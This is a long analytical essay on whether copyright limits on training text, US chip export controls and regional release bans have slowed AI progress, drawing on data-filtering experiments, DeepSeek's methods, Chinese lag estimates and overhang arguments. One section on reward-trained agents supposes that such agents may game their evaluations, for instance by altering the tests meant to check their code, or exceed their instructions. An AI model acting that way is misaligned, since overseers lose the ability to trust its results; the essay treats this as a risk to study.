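Training on newspapers improved the score about twice as much as training on nonfiction, with fewer words. De la Rosa and colleagues measured each gain against the first model before the extra training steps, so some of the gain may come from longer training. Longer training can't explain all of it, because the model trained on fiction got the same extra steps and its score fell. That fall is weak evidence that novels are useless, since the tasks included no creative writing and the model trained on fiction produced more varied text.

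The value of newspapers here seems to contradict the results of Fan and colleagues, who removed news from the training data and found no loss of capability. The most likely reason is that other English-language sites repeat what English-language newspapers report, while there is much less Norwegian text to fall back on. If so, limits on text would hurt performance in small languages first, and English results would be a poor guide to the effect on them.

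The benefit nearly vanished when de la Rosa and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of from scratch. They suggest that Mistral may already have been trained on enough text that more of any kind added little, or that it may have been trained on similar copyrighted material; its makers haven't disclosed what they used. If the second explanation is right, the model only appears to do well without copyrighted text, because its makers had already trained it on some.

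After seeing the findings, some rights-holders disputed what their agreements allowed, and the researchers had to withdraw about 1 billion words of newspaper text before releasing any models. Models retrained without that text performed on par with the earlier ones. Evidently, any single part of a newspaper collection can be worth very little even when the whole collection is worth a lot, which gives publishers a good reason to negotiate together.

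Norway has since acted on this by paying for language models trained on newspaper text, and the National Library has released the first of them free of charge, according to Urke's *Norge betaler for språkmodeller trent på aviser* (2026). Mediebedriftene, the newspapers' trade association, describes the text as licensed in *Ny språkmodell trent på innhold fra norske aviser lansert* (2026).

### From small models to the frontier

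The largest model built under an opt-out rule is probably Apertus, a Swiss model for public use. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025, *Apertus*) trained a 70-billion-parameter version on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a little below the threshold in the European act. They applied opt-outs to old web pages in the same way as Fan and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Apertus. They also changed the training method so that the model could not learn passages word for word, which would matter if more courts treated memorised text as a copy.

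Apertus shows that a developer can honour opt-outs and still find as much text as Caputo's leading model uses. It doesn't show how much capability is lost by honouring them, because nobody trained a second version that ignored them. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the new version improves on the old one on nearly every test, but concede that fully open models, which publish their data and code, still trail those that publish only the finished model. Honouring opt-outs may be part of the reason, but smaller budgets may be too.

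Rough arithmetic can help judge whether the small-model results would hold at larger scale. If the part of a model's prediction error that more text can remove shrinks in proportion to D^−0.3, where D is the number of tokens, then losing 8% of the text increases that part of the error by about 2.5% at any scale, and losing 46% increases it by about 20%. Going from 15 trillion tokens to the Common Pile's 460 billion nearly triples it, before counting any benefit from repeating the text in training. The exponent is an assumption, but it is near published estimates.

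The formula treats all tokens as equally useful. On that assumption, we would expect opt-outs to have a tiny effect on frontier models too, while a licensed-only rule would seriously reduce their capability unless developers bought a great deal of text or found a substitute.

Frontier models may lose more than this, because larger models memorise more readily and so have more rare knowledge to lose. Fan and colleagues wrote 1,000 four-option questions from *New York Times* articles. Their unfiltered model scored 28.9% and their filtered model 27.5%, while guessing would score 25%. GPT-4o, a far larger model from OpenAI, scored 89.8%. The small unfiltered model scored so close to chance that removing the articles could hardly have lowered its score. Fan and colleagues also say that their models were too weak to test reasoning in mathematics and science, where a gap might exist.

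Other differences suggest the loss would be smaller. Larger models learn more from each token, and their developers can afford licences or, as Anthropic did, second-hand books. A deployed model can also search for a fact it never learned, although publishers are suing over that too. Frontier developers also put much more work into the stages after pretraining. In the Norwegian study, even a short round of training on about 5,000 written instructions seemed to narrow the gap between models trained with and without publishers' text.

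Frontier models would probably lose little capability outside a few specialist fields if developers honoured today's opt-outs. The loss could grow if many more sites opted out. The main uncertainty about a licensed-only rule is how far developers could replace human text.

### Text written by models

Synthetic data is training material that a model produces. A developer might take a mathematics problem with a known answer, have a model write a hundred solutions, keep those that reach the right answer, and train the next model on them. The developer might also have a model rewrite a rambling web page as a clear explanation or a list of questions and answers. A few human documents can yield a lot of training text this way.

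Much of the benefit of synthetic text comes from checking the model's answers. Without a check, the output contains mostly what the model had already learned in training, including errors. Checking is easy for arithmetic and for computer programs, which either run or fail, but much harder for facts about the world, because no model can work out the result of a drug trial that its training text doesn't cover. Synthetic text would therefore help least in fields such as medicine, where Fan and colleagues found the most consistent gap. A model could restate a medical paper's findings in new words, and copyright doesn't protect facts, but the developer would still have to copy the paper to do it.

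The legal status of synthetic text is also unclear. Kandpal and colleagues excluded all of it because nobody has established whether the output of a model trained on unlicensed text can carry an open licence. Contracts add further limits. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil model whose developers did not let frontier models write the replies it would learn from, and used models with downloadable weights instead. They still found frontier-model text in two public datasets they had used. One of these was a translation of a collection whose licence forbids commercial use, though the translation's page listed a more permissive licence. A strict rule on training text could therefore restrict synthetic text as well as the unlicensed text it is meant to replace.

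Even a company that owns an enormous archive may prefer to start from a model trained on other people's text. In August 2026, Thomson Reuters (2026), which had just won its appeal against ROSS, announced its own model, Thomson, built for $40 million on "a strong open-source foundation" rather than trained from scratch. According to ITmedia's *「汎用AIにデータを渡すだけ」では専門業務をこなせない？*, that foundation derives from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and the company added 200 billion tokens of its own content, chosen from more than 19 trillion tokens of data. Thomson Reuters says its own early evaluations put Thomson level with frontier models on a range of tasks.

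### Learning from rewards

Reinforcement learning needs less human writing because the model learns from its own attempts at problems, but it works only if some attempts succeed. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. In a hypothetical case with 64 tries, a model with a 1% chance per try would succeed at least once 47% of the time, which is often enough to learn from. A model with a 0.01% chance per try would do so only about 0.6% of the time, so nearly all the computation on that problem would be wasted.

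Pretraining on text raises p to a useful level by teaching the model to understand the question and to imitate the way people work through such problems. A developer with poorer text could therefore start with a weaker model and also need more computation for each gain from reinforcement learning. How much more is an open question, since none of the three experiments applied reinforcement learning to both versions of a model.

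Apertus 1.5 gives some idea of how much better training methods can add under a data rule. Xu and colleagues still honored the opt-outs and added reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. They also trained the model to reason at length before it replies, an optional mode that raised mathematical reasoning scores by up to 20 points in the 8-billion-parameter version. That gain is far larger than any loss from filtering that Fan and colleagues measured, but the tests differ, so one can't subtract the loss from the gain. The gain also came after the original model had been trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, mostly from the web.

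AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, is the usual example of a system that no longer needed human data. Its predecessor AlphaGo first learned from records of human games, while AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and became stronger. But a board game has exact rules and a clear result, so a program can generate unlimited practice games and score them perfectly. Parts of mathematics and programming come close to meeting these conditions, but most uses of language don't.

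### Do lawsuits speed up the search for substitutes?

Some people in online discussions of AI risk have argued that copyright suits slightly accelerate progress. They say developers can make up for losing some text with only a little extra training, while the legal threat makes them work sooner on simulated data, which they will need anyway.

The experiments support part of the argument. The loss in capability looks small if developers exclude only the sites that have opted out, but not if courts require a licence for all text.

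The claim about priorities has much weaker support, because it assumes that developers were neglecting synthetic data until the lawsuits pushed them toward it. That is possible, but they already had strong reasons to look for alternatives, since the world's text is finite and larger pretraining runs were reportedly bringing smaller returns. Progress on Epoch AI's index did speed up after the first copyright suits, but the change coincided with reasoning models, and there is no sign that lawsuits caused those. The best-documented response to legal risk is evidence against the claim, since Anthropic bought printed books to get more human writing lawfully. Legal doubts about synthetic text could also make developers slower to use it. A small acceleration is possible, but this evidence gives no reason to expect one.

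### Would scarce text lead to a different kind of AI?

A more worrying argument is that data limits would push developers away from models that predict text and towards agents trained with rewards to achieve goals. A text predictor learns to continue documents as people would, while an agent learns whatever gets the reward, which may include methods its developers never wanted, such as altering the test meant to check its code. If agents are more dangerous, a law that made text scarce could increase risk even if it slowed progress.

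The incentive is plausible, because reinforcement learning uses little copyrighted text and the Norwegian results suggest that later training may make up for some missing material. It is harder to find a developer that changed course for this reason. Apertus's developers, who accepted strict limits on text, added reinforcement learning and improved tool use. But Thomson Reuters, which has more text than it has yet used, also added a training stage for behaviour and skills. Frontier developers made a similar shift while they were still training on unlicensed text. Since developers with plenty of text made the same choice as those with little, scarcity can't be the main cause, though it might still change how much a developer spends on each stage.

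The argument also rests on too sharp a distinction between the two kinds of AI. Today's agents are text predictors that have had further training, and the arithmetic above suggests that they need a good predictor to start from. A severe shortage of text could therefore hold back agents as well. Further training also doesn't always push a model towards pursuing rewards regardless of the consequences. Xu and colleagues used some of it to make Apertus follow a published charter of principles.

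The experiments described here measured only what models know and can do, so they don't test the safety half of the claim. A fair test would train matched models with plentiful and scarce text, let their developers spend the same total budget as they saw fit, and compare how often each model cheated or exceeded its instructions.

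## Have legal limits on chips and releases slowed AI progress?

Besides restricting text, governments have limited which chips some developers can buy and where companies can offer their products. These limits applied to frontier developers, so they can serve as natural experiments, in which an outside event changes conditions for one group but not another. Nobody can observe what the restricted group would have done without the limits, so any estimate of their effect depends on the comparison group and on what else differed between the two groups.

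### What did the chip controls keep from China?

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips, which it normally refused. The rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both computing speed and interconnect speed, the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, therefore designed the H800, a version of its H100 for China. The H800 matched the H100's computing speed for AI training but exchanged data with other chips in the same machine at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900.

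BIS closed this gap a year later. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, BIS replaced the interconnect test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its size. Nvidia could no longer sell the H800 to China, but Chinese companies kept those they had already bought.

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips that they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how demand for advanced chips fell in China and rose in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, where data centres could apparently serve Chinese customers lawfully. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, was a top customer for rented chips at Oracle and Google. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that its 2023 rule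 already forbade such rentals, though it didn't enforce that reading at the time.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips (Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025), but the Trump administration declined to enforce it. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its second-best AI chip, the H200, in exchange for a payment to the US government. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) discusses whether the law allows this. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). US policy may not be the only obstacle,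 since CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that the Chinese government has been encouraging companies to avoid American chips unless they absolutely need them.

On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule on rentals, due to take effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. A week later the department put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company suspected of smuggling chips, on its list of restricted firms. Congress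 may permanently ban both sales and remote access.

For most of the four years, Chinese developers had older stock, rented chips and probably some smuggled ones. Their results are therefore evidence about the effect of leaky controls, and a strict embargo would probably have a larger effect.

### Which of DeepSeek's methods answered the chip limit?

People who doubt that the controls worked usually point to DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that trained its V3 model on only 2,048 H800s and released it in December 2024. DeepSeek's technical report and a later paper by its engineers describe the methods in detail.

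V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token. Most of the network consists of small sub-networks called experts, and each layer sends a token to eight of its 256 specialised experts. This design, a mixture of experts, saves a great deal of arithmetic. But the experts sit on different chips, often in different machines, so the token's data has to travel. DeepSeek's engineers found that the chips would spend about as long exchanging data as computing, and they took several steps to reduce the cost:

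1. Developers often split the arithmetic of a single layer across the chips in one machine, which requires constant, fast exchange. DeepSeek avoided this during training because the H800's links were too slow.
2. The engineers let each token visit experts in at most four machines, which cut traffic on the network between machines.
3. They scheduled the work so that a chip could compute on one batch of text while it exchanged data for another.
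4. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic, and wrote low-level code for them.

The engineers avoided splitting individual layers in direct response to the export rule, since Nvidia had slowed the H800's links to comply with it. The other steps are less clearly responses to the rule, because they deal largely with the network between machines, which the rule did not slow and which developers with H100s also have to manage. The slow links inside each machine probably made the engineers more careful with all their traffic, but they had reason to do this work even without the rule.

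DeepSeek's other well-known savings have little to do with the H800's limitations. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which can roughly double the speed, but the H100 supports this too. It also compressed the information about earlier text that the model stores and reuses as it writes. This saves memory, but the H800 had as much memory as the H100. V3 also uses a mixture of experts, a method Google researchers had published work on for language models in 2017, long before the controls. A general shortage of chips could have encouraged DeepSeek to adopt these methods, but a limited budget would have done the same.

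### Did scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

The economist John Hicks argued in 1932 that when an input becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it, an effect now called induced innovation. If the chip controls had this effect, Chinese developers should get more capability from each computing operation than developers who could buy chips freely. Epoch AI publishes a table of models with its capabilities index, which allows a rough check.

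GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126 on the index, and OpenAI used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train it. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, scores 133 and took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixth as many. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, which would be about sevenfold over 21 months. V3's higher score suggests that DeepSeek beat this trend, but most of the reduction in compute is what we would expect from ordinary algorithmic progress.

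A closer comparison is between Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which came out within two weeks of each other in the summer of 2025 and took almost the same compute, about 4.8 and 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Alibaba's model scores 146 and OpenAI's 141. The five-point gap is weak evidence that scarcity made Alibaba more efficient, because the confidence intervals overlap and OpenAI built a smaller model so that it would be cheap to run.

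Distillation could also explain some of the difference. A developer distils a stronger model by training a weaker one on its answers, which is much cheaper than discovering the same skills independently. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai, another Chinese developer, may have illegally distilled GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to build its GLM-5.2. Nobody has proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the practice is common, some of the apparent efficiency of Chinese training comes from the compute that American developers used to train the original models.

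### Did the controls hold China back?

DeepSeek's own statements support the opposing claim, that efficiency could not make up for the lost scale. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In their report on V3.2, a model from December 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that it had narrower world knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

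Epoch AI's estimates are consistent with this. DeepSeek's training compute grew only from 3.3 to 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations between V3 and V3.2, while OpenAI used perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, a figure Epoch AI marks as speculative. DeepSeek's score rose from 133 to 146 in those eleven months, about as fast as the frontier, so it evidently could rise without much more training compute. The main caveat is that V3 answered directly while V3.2 can reason before it answers, and a developer can make that switch only once.

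Chip controls can push a developer toward more efficient methods and still slow it down, because effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. As a hypothetical example, if controls left a developer with a tenth of the chips it would otherwise have used, and scarcity led it to methods twice as efficient, its effective compute would still be a fifth of what it would have been. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could apply them to much larger clusters. For controls to have helped China on net, the efficiency gain they caused would have to outweigh the loss of chips and also be hard for others to copy, and the evidence for a gain that large is poor.

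It is harder to determine how much the controls reduced the scale of Chinese AI development. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined. But CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, puts Z.ai's revenue that year at $105 million. A company of that size could not have matched Anthropic's spending even with unrestricted access to chips.

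Larger Chinese companies are a better test because they have the money. The chips approved by May included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* (Kozlowskyj, 2026) reports Chinese orders for more than two million H200s, worth up to $14 billion. That is only about $7,000 a chip, which seems too low, so at least one of the two numbers is probably wrong. Even so, the figures indicate that some Chinese companies wanted many more American chips than they could get.

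Scarcity may also have spurred innovation in Chinese chips. CSIS cites a projection by TrendForce, a market research firm, that domestic suppliers will have half of China's AI chip market in 2026. A larger share doesn't necessarily mean many more chips, since it also rises when imports fall. Scarcity may also not be the only cause, since Beijing wanted to replace foreign chips well before 2022. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese chips are catching up in stated specifications but that their software is unstable and poorly documented. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years.

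### How far behind are Chinese models?

If the controls slowed Chinese developers, the delay should appear in the gap between their models and the best American ones. Most measurements of this gap cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nearly all the strongest of these are now Chinese. Epoch AI, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute have all measured the gap, the last of these in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a more recent result.

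| What the evaluators compared | Chinese or open models | Lag behind the frontier | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, China and US | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| General capability, open and closed | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Five domains, including unpublished tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
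| General capability | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Level with GPT-5.2, from 6 months earlier | CAISI |
| Cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Cyber tasks | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Four months is a low estimate of how far open models lag behind the best models. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best model overall had not been significantly better. An open model counted as having caught up if it scored higher in just 5% of statistical resamples. Requiring the open model's actual score to be higher gives a lag of six months. Open models trailed by 8 points on average, which is about seven months of progress at the frontier's pace of 14 points a year.

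The choice of tests matters even more. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, CAISI found V4 Pro about two months behind. On a public test of graduate-level science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On CAISI's unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to do well on tests they have seen, and *How far behind are open models?* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

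UK AISI's range of four to seven months for the cyber lag has a similar complication, because it understates how far V4-Pro trails on long attacks. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. UK AISI also ran a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not at the frontier even at release. However, UK AISI treats long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

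Such tests have given little support to claims that the gap has closed. When Moonshot, a Beijing company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten leading American models at front-end coding. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the same network attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while those American models did so in about 20.

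Chinese developers might have trailed without the controls, so a gap of this kind does not measure the controls' effect. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first rules, so it does not show the gap before them. The trend is somewhat more informative, because the lag should have kept growing if the controls had cut the rate of Chinese progress and nothing had offset this. Epoch AI's average lag for open models was three months in the period before November 2025 and four months in early 2026. UK AISI's cyber gap, which was 6 to 10 months in 2025, has since shrunk. Neither change suggests that China is falling steadily further behind.

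The most plausible reading is that the controls have delayed Chinese models by some months at most and have had little visible effect on their rate of improvement so far. A fairly constant lag could also result from copying, since a developer that follows closely will speed up when the leader does. (Whether a follower could overtake a leader that paused is a separate matter.)

### Do researchers need many chips to find better methods?

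Chip controls would slow progress for longer if they also kept researchers from discovering better algorithms. To test whether they would, Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI, looked at how much compute past discoveries had needed. He listed 36 methods that developers had used to pretrain Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. Where a method's original paper gave enough detail, he estimated the total operations in its experiments and the combined speed of the hardware.

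Barnett then counted how many of the 36 methods researchers could have developed under two kinds of compute cap. A cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half, as would a hardware cap of eight H100s. Nine of the methods needed almost no operations, often because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics and could be checked without training a model. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that China probably already has enough hardware for the research.

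A cap on operations and a cap of eight H100s would restrict different research. Either would have allowed the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It was developed on a single machine with eight older chips and took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/80,000 of the number DeepSeek used to train V3. ZeRO, a method that saves memory by spreading a model's training data structures across many chips, took a negligible number of operations but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s, so only the cap on operations would have allowed it.

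Barnett counts every method as equally useful and acknowledges that future work should measure how much each one contributed. Weighting the methods by their contribution could change the answer a lot. Suppose that all the methods together triple training efficiency each year, and that the ones a cap still allows supply a share *w* of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Efficiency under the cap would then grow by a factor of 3ʷ a year. The values of *w* in this table are invented.

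| Share of the gain from methods still allowed (*w*) | Growth in efficiency per year | Time to a ninefold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no cap) | 3.0 times | 2 years |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 2.2 years |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 4 years |
| 10% | 1.1 times | 20 years |

If the half of methods allowed under a cap supplied half of the gain, the cap would double the time needed for any given improvement. Whether that is a dramatic slowdown depends partly on how "dramatic" is defined, but many people who want time for safety research would welcome it. The transformer took little compute to develop, which suggests that methods needing little compute can be among the most valuable and supports Barnett's conclusion.

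The data have other limits, which don't all bias Barnett's estimate in the same direction. Papers rarely report failed experiments, and a method that works on a small model often needs compute-heavy tests at full scale, so the true compute behind each discovery was higher than he estimated. But the researchers he studied had no reason to save compute. Under a cap, they could have run smaller experiments or run their chips for longer, and looked for methods that work with little compute. He also left out closed models and everything after pretraining, including the reinforcement learning behind recent reasoning models.

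The past may also be a poor guide because research requires more and more compute. Among methods that needed a significant number of operations, the operations required grew about 2.5-fold each year. If this continues, the median method in 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. A fixed cap would then rule out a larger share of new discoveries than it would have in the past, and Barnett accepts that caps at those levels might slow algorithmic progress.

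### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Limits on release take effect after a developer has built the model. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on such data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training.

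The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied Italy's ChatGPT ban in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They tracked more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in Italian programmers' output after the ban with the change over the same days in other European countries, where ChatGPT was still available. By this measure, Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two business days and then recovered. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose at the same time, so many Italians had probably found a way around the block.

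Halving output seems too large an effect for a chatbot that was four months old, and the result changed with a larger sample. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered over 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced Italian users produced more and better code in the short term after losing ChatGPT, while experienced users became less productive on routine tasks. Public code on GitHub is only part of what programmers write, and other AI coding tools remained available.

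Both results concern people who used a finished model. The ban did not stop OpenAI's researchers in San Francisco from training the next model. It could have slowed them only through the loss of four weeks of Italian revenue and feedback, which would have been tiny for a company with users around the world. No study has found an effect on OpenAI's later models, and any effect would be nearly impossible to detect.

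### Late launches in the European Union

Several companies have also launched AI products later in the European Union than elsewhere. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in the United States and Britain in March 2023 but didn't release it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator asked for more information. Anthropic launched its Claude chatbot in the EU in May 2024, ten months after its American and British launch. Apple brought its AI features to iPhones in the EU in spring 2025, about five months late, and blamed the delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law.

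Britain kept almost the same data protection law when it left the EU, yet it got Bard and Claude at the same time as the United States. The wording of the law therefore cannot by itself explain why they reached the EU later. Regulators may have enforced the law differently, or the companies may have had commercial reasons to wait. Google added support for more than 40 languages on the day Bard reached the EU, so part of the delay may have been for translation.

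In these cases the developer had already built the product, and the delay affected only who could use it. A company can keep using a model in its own research while European customers wait. Over time, lost European sales could reduce what a developer spends on chips. But the speed-up on Epoch AI's index came while these delays were common, so any such effect was small compared with whatever was driving progress.

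Meta is a partial exception, because its dispute with the Irish regulator concerned training as well as release. In June 2024 the regulator asked Meta to hold off training its models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta agreed and postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, which arrived in March 2025. Meta began training on the posts that May, almost a year later than planned. It kept training on its other data in the meantime, but many of the missing posts were in languages other than English, so its models may have been somewhat worse at European languages and local subjects.

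## Does progress jump when a limit is lifted?

Meta did not train on Europeans' posts for most of a year, but the posts stayed on its servers, and it could train on all of them once the dispute ended. Critics who warn of overhang expect chips and better methods to build up in the same way under a limit, on a much larger scale, and to be put to use once it is lifted.

OpenAI used a version of this overhang argument in 2023 to explain why many of its staff hoped powerful AI would arrive soon. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than humans, would be better than a sudden one. *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes a passage saying that an early arrival would more likely bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". Takeoff here means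 the progression from the first AGI to much more powerful successors. The world has fewer chips now than it will probably have in ten years, so an AGI built soon would have less spare hardware to expand into.

For a legal limit to cause a jump, four things have to happen in order:

1. The limit makes developers train weaker models than they otherwise would. A limit set too high does nothing. A cap of 10²⁸ operations, for example, would have allowed perhaps 150 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Developers may also evade a limit by training in secret or moving abroad.
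2. The inputs they would have used accumulate. This doesn't happen if the limit restricts the inputs themselves, or if companies stop buying chips they can't use.
3. The limit ends suddenly. A government might instead keep it for good, loosen it in stages or replace it with other rules.
4. Developers quickly turn the stock into better models. They may lack the money, engineers or experience to do so.

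*Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, calls the claim that slowing AI leads to faster progress later "far too strong" as a general rule. What developers could do without the limit doesn't matter if the limit is stable and nobody can evade it.

### Catching up or starting again

AI Impacts describes two simplified models of what happens when a developer resumes after a pause. In the first, the developer catches up to the level of capability it would have reached without the pause. In the second, it starts from where it stopped and improves at the old rate, so a one-year pause causes a permanent one-year delay. AI Impacts thinks the truth is somewhere in between but doesn't know where.

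The catch-up share is the fraction of missed progress, from 0 to 1, that developers recover soon after the limit ends. Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index would otherwise rise by 15 points a year, close to its recent pace, but a law freezes it for 12 months.

| Catch-up share | Jump after the limit ends | Gain over the starting level a year later | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 15 points | 12 months |
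| 0.5 | 7.5 points | 22.5 points | 6 months |
| 1 | 15 points | 30 points | None |

A one-year freeze delays capability by a full year only if there is no rebound when the freeze is lifted. The larger the jump, the shorter the lasting delay, and a full rebound would leave no lasting effect on the level of capability. However large the jump, capability still stays at the frozen level for the 12 months before it.

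A faster recovery makes the jump feel more abrupt. If developers recovered all 15 points over three months while also making their usual progress, the index would rise by 18.75 points, five times the normal pace.

The share also affects how much of its lead a developer would permanently lose by pausing alone. After a one-year pause, it would lose almost none if the share is near 1 and about a year if the share is near 0.

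### What sets the catch-up share?

A rough calculation shows how much the catch-up share depends on whether developers keep getting chips during the freeze. It uses the invented growth rates from earlier, fourfold a year for compute and threefold for methods, and assumes that index points rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. The catch-up share is then the logarithm of the growth developers achieve during the freeze, divided by the logarithm of 12.

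| During a 12-month freeze | Growth in usable effective compute | Catch-up share | Jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and methods both grow as usual | 12 times | 1 | 15 points |
| Chips grow as usual, methods at half pace | 6.9 times | 0.78 | 11.7 points |
| Chips grow as usual, methods stand still | 4 times | 0.56 | 8.4 points |
| Chips stand still, methods grow at half pace | 1.7 times | 0.22 | 3.3 points |
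| Both stand still | None | 0 | 0 points |

These are best seen as upper limits, because the calculation assumes a developer can use everything it has accumulated in its next model as well as if it had trained all the models in between. AI Impacts expects a training run of 10²⁸ operations to go better if the developer did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though it can't say how much better. One reason is that larger clusters break down more often, and engineers who have never run anything that large will have to learn to cope with it. If a cluster of 16,000 chips breaks down every three hours, one of 160,000 equally reliable chips will break down every 18 minutes.

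Funding could also slow progress after a limit is lifted. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors could in theory pay for a huge increase in compute at once but will prefer to increase it gradually, checking the returns from each product before they pay for a larger one. Projects also take longer to go from start to release with each tenfold increase in compute. A freeze on capability would deprive investors of the intermediate products they use to judge whether the next step is worth the price.

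AI progress leads to further progress in several ways that a freeze would interrupt. Better models bring in revenue, attract investors and researchers, produce useful data and speed up research. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the speed-up in research now matters a good deal. Developers whose models stop improving lose the extra speed that better models would have given them, and they can't get it back by buying chips. AI Impacts lists one opposing effect, that frightening new capabilities might lead governments or companies to hold AI back. It still expects the feedback to favour progress on balance, which makes a full catch-up less realistic.

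A limit's effect on research into methods is harder to predict. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. He is well placed to know as OpenAI's chief scientist, but he gives no figures. Barnett's list of past discoveries suggests otherwise, since about half of the methods on it needed so little compute that a severe cap would have allowed them. The two are easier to reconcile if the law caps only the size of a single training run. Researchers would then keep all their chips and might have more of them free for smaller experiments than before, so their methods could keep improving at close to the usual pace.

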